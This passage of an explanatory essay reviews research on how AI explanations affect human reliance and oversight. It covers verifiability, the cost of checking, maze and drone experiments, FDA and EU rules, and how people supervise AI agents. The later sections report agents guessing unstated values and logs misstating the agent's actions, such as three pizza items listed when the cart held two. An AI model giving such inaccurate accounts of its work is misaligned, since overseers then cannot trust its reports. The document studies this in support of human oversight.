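By the same arithmetic, accuracy can rise just because an explanation leads people to accept more of a good system's answers. An experiment can rule this out only if it includes enough wrong outputs to show how people respond to them, and many include only a few. Each person in the tutoring experiment saw four wrong outputs under each kind of explanation. Chen and colleagues also made the first five judgements under each kind correct, so that early mistakes wouldn't put people off.

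Practice may change the results too. The teams' share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18% over the trivia tournament, as players learned which systems to choose and when to believe them. Most of the other experiments lasted one session, which gave people little time to learn what a good explanation from that system looked like.

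## Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Explanations may have helped with the law school questions but not with the visual puzzles because the law school explanations were easier to check. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, think differences like this account for most of the conflicting results from experiments with users. They argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets the operator verify the output, which usually means with less effort than solving the problem alone would take. Verifiability here means how easily and reliably the operator can check an output using what the explanation shows.

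Their argument begins with an operator who receives answers she can't check. If she accepts them all, she will be as accurate as the system, and if she ignores them all, she will be as accurate as she is alone. To do better than either, she has to find out which answers are right.

She can seldom learn that from an account of the system's reasoning. The system may have a believable reason for a wrong answer, as with the review that opened with praise, or a visibly bad reason for a right one. In the second case, an operator who rejects the answer makes a mistake, and one who keeps an open mind still has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation has saved her no work.

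Some explanations let the user check the system's answer. Suppose a system claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path. Finding the path may take a long search, but checking it only requires following it. Fok and Weld compare this to the NP-complete problems of computer science, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may take exponentially long, but anyone can check one by looking once at each connection.

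When checking is this easy, even a bad system helps. In Fok and Weld's example, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 classes. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%, while the system is right only 10% of the time. Both can tell from its explanations when it is right, and otherwise they answer for themselves. Avery's accuracy becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

and Blake's becomes 0.55. The explanations describe nothing about how the system works that either of them needs to know.

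The last premise is that few of the tasks researchers have studied allow such a check. Fok and Weld list 29 results from published experiments. They judge that the explanation did not enable verification in 21 of these, and in those 21, people working with the system did no better than the person or the system alone, whichever was better. In five, the explanation did enable verification, and people working with the system did better than either alone. In the other three, people working with the system also did better than either alone, but they did so even without explanations.

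This pattern would be stronger evidence if someone other than Fok and Weld had decided which explanations enabled verification. They classify the short explanations of law school questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment as not enabling it. ChatGPT-5's longer explanations of such questions later helped people do better than the system, but it is hard to say whether anyone would have called those explanations verifiable before seeing that result.

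### Answers that nobody can check in time

A judge setting bail can't check whether the defendant will commit a crime next year, and a lender can't check whether an applicant will repay. If explanations help only by letting people check an answer, they seem useless for many of the decisions where people most want them.

Fok and Weld largely accept this. Two loan applicants with identical files may receive the same prediction, and then one defaults and the other repays. No explanation drawn from the files could have helped the lender tell them apart, and it would be odd to call the lender's reliance on the prediction appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other.

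They therefore propose a different standard, strategy-graded reliance. Under this standard, an operator relies on a system appropriately if she accepts its output when she can expect it to do better than she would. A person who is right 60% of the time should accept advice from a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even if that particular answer turns out to be wrong. Photographers do something similar when they leave a camera on automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it fails.

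This is a fairer way to judge the lender, but it doesn't help her find the bad forecasts. A good record over thousands of loans gives her good reason to trust the scores in general. But if that record is all she has, she will defer to them every time, so she can't improve on the system.

Forecasts depend on facts that exist now, and some of those facts can be checked. A lender can't check whether an applicant will default, but she can check whether the missed payment that lowered the score was this applicant's or belonged to someone with the same name. An explanation that names the payment saves her from going through the whole file. She can also look for what the forecast omitted, as a judge could notice that a forecast left out the seriousness of a crime. These checks can catch some wrong forecasts, though they can't show that a forecast is right. Fok and Weld allow for such partial checks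 when they describe verification as a spectrum, and they mention a cancer classifier that highlights something outside the lung.

### What a check is worth

Even an operator who could check an output may decide not to. Let *q* be the chance that the output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss she would avoid by finding it, and *c* the cost of checking, in the same units as *L*. Checking pays when

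*q · d · L > c*

Suppose an AI system is wrong one time in ten, a check finds 60% of its errors, and an undetected error costs the user $100. A check then saves her an average of 0.1 × 0.6 × $100 = $6. If a check costs $10, she does better to accept the output unchecked, but if an explanation cuts that cost to $3, she should check.

| What the operator does | Cost of checking | Expected loss from errors | Total |
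| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts without checking | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Checks without the explanation | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Checks with the explanation | 3 | 4 | 7 |

So an operator who accepts a wrong output may not have been careless. When *c* is 10, her best policy is to accept every output, even though she is then no more accurate than the system.

By the same formula, a more accurate system can discourage checking. If the system is wrong only one time in 50, a check is worth 1.2, which is less than its cost of 3 even with the explanation.

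She decides whether to check based on her own estimate of *q*. A fluent explanation might cut the cost of checking to 3 but also lead her to believe that the system is wrong only 4% of the time. She would then value a check at 2.4 and skip it, although it is worth 6. An explanation can also be quick to read but reveal few errors. If *d* falls to 0.2, the check is worth only 2. The two-sentence explanations of law school questions may have had this problem.

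False alarms reduce the value further. If checking leads her to reject 5% of correct outputs, at a loss of 100 each, she loses 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average. That leaves 1.5 of the original 6, which no longer covers a cost of 3.

### Testing the idea with mazes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) varied how much effort it took to check the AI's answer and how much people gained by checking. In five studies, 731 people recruited online had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its path drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

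The first study varied how hard the mazes were. On a 10 × 10 grid, which people could easily solve themselves, the drawn path didn't notably change how often they accepted wrong exits. On a 50 × 50 grid it reduced over-reliance, and accuracy also rose in an exploratory analysis. The researchers had predicted an effect on a 25 × 25 grid too, but didn't find one. They suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough. That is possible, but the theory doesn't include a threshold for how hard a task has to be.

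In the second study, some people got the path in words ("left, up, right, up") beside the maze. They accepted more wrong exits than people with drawn paths, and about as many as people with no explanation. This is the best evidence for the theory, because the written and drawn paths described the same route and differed almost only in how much effort they took to use.

When 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, they also accepted fewer wrong exits for the larger bonus, which amounts to raising *L*. In the last study, people could solve a maze with only the suggested exit for 100 credits, or one with an explanation for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions.

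Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice and not an unavoidable human weakness. The experiments support this for mazes, but the explanations were unrealistically good because every wrong answer came with a mistake that a careful reader could see. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. A real system would have to detect its own mistakes to mark them this way, and then people would not need to check for them.

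### Four designs

Designers can lower the cost of checking, or they can make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Here is how four designs might present the same choice between two drugs to a doctor:

| Design | What the doctor sees |
| --- | --- |
| Cited source | "Drug A", with the sentence from the hospital's guideline that recommends it |
| Contrastive explanation | "Drug A rather than drug B, because B is unsafe with the patient's heart medicine" |
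| Evidence without a recommendation | Findings for and against A, and findings for and against B |
| Own answer first | A box for her own choice, and the system's choice once she has filled it in |

A cited source works best when the answer is a fact that someone has written down. Fok and Weld give the example of a system that says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted text. The reader can check the answer in a few seconds without knowing any physics. Fok and Weld also count as a success an experiment by González and colleagues, in which people judged answers to questions from Wikipedia. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute that success to the work the explanations saved, since such questions are hard to answer unaided. Similarly, the trivia teams abandoned more wrong answers when an explanation cited clues from the question.

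A more precise citation saves the doctor more effort. A link to a 40-page guideline may leave her checking effort at 10, while quoting the relevant sentence reduces it to 3. But the sentence only shows that the guideline recommends the drug. She still has to decide whether the recommendation suits this patient, as with the rule about tetracycline. She also may not read the citation if its presence alone reassures her.

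A contrastive explanation gives the reason for one answer rather than another. It can save work because she needs to examine only the points on which the two differ. If two diagnoses both fit five of a patient's six symptoms, the sixth is the one to check. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits in which the task is to find the nearest. A path to one exit would hardly help, they predict, but the shortest paths to all three would, because people could compare them. (People would still have to trust that each path was the shortest to its exit.)

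MYCIN, RIETO and the StarCraft explainer could all answer "why not?" questions, though the StarCraft experiment did not test whether the answers helped people judge a move. If a system explains its choice of drug A by comparing it with an obviously unsuitable drug, A will look good whether or not it is right, so it is safer to let the doctor name the alternative.

Miller would go further and remove the recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposes that systems help people test their own hypotheses by showing evidence for and against each one. His design shows both sides to everyone, whereas RIETO showed the other side only to users who asked. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies this design to skin images, listing the visible features that count for and against each possible diagnosis.

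Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version based on the weight of evidence. The usual definition of the weight that a finding *e* gives to a hypothesis *h* is

log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

Suppose a feature appears in 60% of melanomas and 15% of harmless moles. Its weight is log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. Another feature appears in 20% of melanomas and 40% of harmless moles, so its weight is log 0.5, or about −0.69. If the two are otherwise unrelated, a mole with both has a total weight of about 0.69, which doubles the odds of melanoma. But if the chance of melanoma was only 10% before considering these features, it rises only to about 18%. A doctor who saw only that the evidence favoured melanoma could easily overestimate the danger.

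People who used this design made more accurate decisions than people who got a recommendation or people who got only an explanation. They also relied on the system less. Le and colleagues report slightly more under-reliance than with recommendations, which could be a serious drawback with a very accurate system. Miller himself thinks recommendations may remain best for decisions made at scale.

The remaining design makes the operator think before she sees the answer. Asking for her own decision first is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people reason analytically. Another is delaying the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such features reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations alone did. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people also accepted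 fewer correct answers, and they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

Forced reflection doesn't make a check cheaper, since the operator has to solve the problem every time. Its advantage is that it shows her where a check is worth making. Suppose she is right 80% of the time and the system 90%, their mistakes are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They will disagree in 28% of cases, made up of 10% in which the system is wrong and 18% in which only she is. After a disagreement, the chance that the system is wrong is

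0.10 / 0.28 ≈ 0.36

With the earlier values of *d* and *L*, a check is now worth about 21, so it is worth doing even if it costs 10. When the operator and the system agree, she doesn't need to check. But when they disagree, the system is right almost two-thirds of the time. An operator who always keeps her own answer would be right only 80% of the time, and she would do better to accept the system's answer every time.

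A quoted source is the obvious choice for a question of fact, because the operator can check it in seconds. Asking for her own answer makes more sense when errors would have serious consequences and she is good at the task. Judging by Le and colleagues' results, showing evidence without a recommendation is promising when she has to choose between a few options, though it takes her more effort even on easy cases.

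### Separate advice from each source

Splitting the advice by source also gives people more to check. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this in its used-car experiment. The researchers expected people to examine the car more closely when the verdicts from the photographs and the specifications conflicted.

With the extra information, people accepted more of the combined advice, whether it was right or wrong. The share who followed it when it was right rose from 69.8% to 74.7%, but the share who overrode it when it was wrong fell from 41.9% to 35.8%. That drop was largest when the two verdicts agreed, from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, people overrode about 46% of wrong advice with or without the extra information.

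The two verdicts showed people what the system had concluded but gave them no new information about the car. They also weren't independent, because both came from separate runs of the same language model, GPT-5.1. Like two appraisers who had trained together, the runs might make the same mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appeared. In the formula, agreement lowered people's estimate of *q* without giving them a way to raise *d*.

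The paper proposes showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining the conflict. In the experiment, each explanation drew on only one source. A contrastive explanation might be that the photographs suggest a fair price because the paint is good, while the mileage suggests the car is overpriced. A buyer could then decide whether the paint or the mileage matters more. The researchers did not test this proposal. It would help only if conflicts signal errors, and the cars they chose for the experiment ruled that out.

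### Independent review in American and European law

Under American law, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device can depend on whether a health professional can check the software's recommendations. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that Congress excluded certain decision support software from the definition of a device in 2016. To qualify, software must meet four criteria. The last, quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, requires that the software be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. Software that fails the test is still legal, but it is subject to the rules for devices.

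The current guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued on 6 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Some summaries of the January changes by law firms and legal publishers may describe the earlier version. One article in the National Law Review lists what software should disclose, including its data sources, methods, validation and limitations in plain language, and information specific to the patient. These disclosures go well beyond a replay, because a doctor could use the patient's details and the cited studies to test the advice.

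The FDA also considers how much time the doctor has. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that software for time-critical decisions may fail the independent review test, although the agency hasn't defined "time-critical". This fits the cost model, because in an emergency the minutes a doctor spends checking can harm the patient, so *c* is high however clear the explanation is. Another article in the National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider the software's level of automation.

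The FDA has become more lenient in one respect. Hooper Lundy reports that it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, if the other criteria are met. Previously, such software had to offer a list. This change may not matter much, since the radiologists often followed GPT-4's wrong first choice even when they had a list of five. A larger weakness is that the statute's test is based on what the software is intended to enable, so a product could meet it by giving a doctor everything she needs for a review that she never has time to do.

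The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI built into products such as medical devices. *Article 13* requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. *Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it.

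Awareness may correct an operator's estimate of *q*, but it doesn't make errors easier to find. Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule requires the check itself, not just the means to check, although it need not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under the law.

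These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to move the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The date for AI built into regulated products is now 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply. Those standards could specify what an operator must be able to check and how quickly, which the two articles do not.

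## Explanations for people supervising a running system

People who fly with an autopilot, control several drones, run a power plant or supervise an AI agent have to decide whether to intervene while the system keeps acting. A doctor can leave a scan on the screen while she looks up a citation, but a pilot can't stop the aircraft to find out why the autopilot is turning. People supervising a running system also have to foresee its next action, because it may be impossible to undo by the time it looks wrong.

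Supervisors also have to divide their attention. Suppose an operator supervises six drones, and each proposes a change of plan every five minutes. She gets 72 proposals an hour, which take 54 minutes to review at 45 seconds each. If each proposal included an explanation that took another 10 seconds to read, the total would rise to 66 minutes. She would have to approve some proposals unread, so time spent checking one drone can cause her to miss errors on the others.

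### Situation awareness and agent transparency

This operator needs what aviation and robotics researchers call situation awareness. In 1995, Endsley defined it as knowledge of the state of a changing environment, with three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) illustrates these levels with a military pilot who sees three enemy aircraft, works out their objective from how close together they are and where they are flying, and predicts whether they will attack.

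*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) uses these levels to list what an automated system should show its operator. Level 1 covers the system's state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasons, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain these forecasts are.

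Here is how a planning program might present one task, sending a drone to inspect an unidentified boat:

| Level | What the display shows | What the operator might know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: what the system is doing | "Sending drone 2 to the boat by the northern route. Fuel 60%." | The commander wants a different boat inspected |
| 2: why | "Drone 1 is closer but has no night camera. The southern route crosses a no-fly zone." | The no-fly zone ended an hour ago |
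| 3: what it expects | "Arrival in 12 to 19 minutes. The wind report is three hours old." | The boat will reach harbour in 15 minutes |

At each level, the operator can compare the display with information the program doesn't have. MYCIN's replays gave information at the first two levels. The forecast adds what will probably happen if she approves the plan. Without it, she might approve an otherwise sensible plan that gets the drone to its destination too late.

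Chen and colleagues acknowledge that more information means more to read, and suggest replacing some of the text with pictures. On one proposed map, the vehicles that can arrive soonest have the largest icons, and the opacity of an icon shows how well the vehicle suits the task. An operator can see at a glance why the program didn't choose the nearest vehicle. Chen and colleagues also think that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome, without the reasons. This is plausible, but Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested it.

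### Experiments with drones, convoys and ships

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed several unmanned vehicles with help from a program that recommended one plan and offered a second choice. Each participant ran eight missions on each of three versions of the display, and the recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight.

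Bhaskara reports the rates for the two fuller displays and how much they improved on the basic one. The other figures follow from these, if rejecting a wrong plan meant choosing the right one:

| What the display showed | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The plan | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| The plan and the reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| The plan, the reasons and the uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

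Always accepting the recommended plan would have been right 62.5% of the time. The fuller displays made people accept more right plans and fewer wrong ones. The statements about uncertainty, such as that the effect of fog on speed was uncertain, mainly helped people reject wrong plans and hardly changed how often they accepted right ones. Workload and response time did not increase.

The task suited explanations unusually well. The program went wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions, and participants received messages about this information, so they could check the program's reasons against them. The information behind the recommendations was also always accurate. A real planner with a broken fuel sensor would display the wrong fuel level and might use it to justify a bad plan. The participants were college students with no experience of the job to rely on.

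A later version of the experiment by Stowers and colleagues separated uncertainty from other forecasts. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), people again did best with the most information, but this time they took longer to respond. For the operator with six drones, the extra seconds might cancel the benefit.

More information can also make decisions worse. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy while a program recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason and the age of the information, such as one hour. The second group chose better routes and was less complacent than the first, but adding the age of the information removed this benefit.

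A report's age should be useful because fog may clear in an hour. But the display didn't explain what the age implied, and participants had other tasks. A statement that the fog had probably cleared would have spared them from working that out. In a second experiment, where people had information about both routes, the reasons seemed to help nobody, and they hurt the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

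In 2003, Dzindolet and colleagues reported that people who learned why an automated aid might make mistakes trusted it more, even when the extra trust was unwarranted. Such a general explanation applies to every output, so it may make an operator more forgiving without helping her identify which outputs to reject. In Mercado's experiment, by contrast, the uncertainty information concerned the specific plan the operator was considering.

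Reviews of this research are cautiously positive. Bhaskara examined five studies and found that giving a system's reasons generally improved performance, but adding forecasts or uncertainty did not reliably do so. None of the three studies that measured workload found an increase. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) covered 17 experiments and found that transparency tended to improve awareness and performance without adding to workload when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it. The review does not extend this conclusion to people who only monitor a system, and results varied with the task and the display.

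Explanations increase workload in some cases. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* cites an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets but slowed them down and increased their workload.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 ship's navigators with a system for avoiding collisions and grounding. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected awareness and performance, but not workload, in this kind of work.

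### Reviewing the work of AI agents

Most AI agents now in use are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise such agents. The developers set limits before the work began, planned it with the agent, watched it in progress and reviewed the result. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews with 17 developers as showing that they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews.

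*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studies what people notice when they use Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. The agent shows a plan the user can edit, a log of every action with comments and screenshots, summaries of groups of actions, and a final answer. It also asks for approval before doing anything irreversible.

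Twelve employees of a technology company ran three tasks at once. In one, an AI agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had guessed a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Three of those six participants noticed the guess, but none of the three got the right answer. The log contained the evidence, but participants found it long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

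The researchers then made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A cited summary linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. Twelve people judged finished tasks with each display, and the full log was always available.

| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
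| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who wrongly accepted an answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart encouraged this by showing sensible steps without showing whether the agent had done each one properly. With the specification, people had to compare the result with what the task required.

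The experiment doesn't firmly establish the ranking. Each display had its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. People also spent longer with the specification and consulted the full log more often, which may have helped them find errors.

In a final study, another interface built around requirements and assumptions helped 12 participants find errors faster, but their accuracy improved only slightly. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the effects as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The effect was −0.65 on time and 0.18 on accuracy. When participants missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than with the old interface (*g* = 0.85).

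Approving a plan beforehand may be of limited help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not support appropriate trust. An agent can also make mistakes while carrying out a sound plan. When participants asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, most of the failures occurred because the agent did not scroll down to the relevant section. Reviewing a plan to "search the appetizers" would not have revealed this problem.

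Approving actions one at a time also has limits. When the agent asked for approval, participants wanted to be able to suggest an alternative as well as accept or reject its proposal. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents, in which the method had a larger effect on how many problematic actions people were exposed to than on their ability to correct them.

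The best figures on how often people catch errors come from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. The participants could read and run the agent's code, ask it questions and run a set of automatic checks. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the checks did not detect.

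Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 tasks in which they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Python beginners fixed 17% and advanced Python programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no difference. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have been spent repairing the code.

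A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the drop may be smaller than it looks. Designers still have a reason to put a warning next to the action it concerns, because a general warning at the start of a session may wear off before it is needed.

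### Does a full log repeat the faults of replay?

A full log shares several faults with MYCIN's replays. It can be too long to read, it presents bad steps the same way as good ones, and it mostly records what the system did. An operator also needs to know what the agent looked for and couldn't find, and which sources it never opened. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents could get different prices. Only two participants noticed. Anyone who saw "assumes you are not a resident" beside the answer could have checked it without reading the log.

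Logs can also misreport what the system did, a problem that MYCIN's replays largely avoided. Much of an agent's log is commentary written by a language model, which, like a chain of thought, may be wrong. One participant ordered a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

A shorter display doesn't remove this problem if it draws on the same commentary. When the researchers prepared their specifications by hand, they ticked a requirement whenever the log recorded it as complete, even if the agent hadn't completed it. The specification for the pizza order would therefore have shown a tick beside all three items.

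Operators still need the full record. Eight participants ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, and the original interface with its full log came first on average, although all 12 participants as a group liked it least overall. Participants wanted an overview that let them open the details. For the pizza order, the overview could show the cart itself next to the list of requested items, so the user would see that one was missing before she paid.
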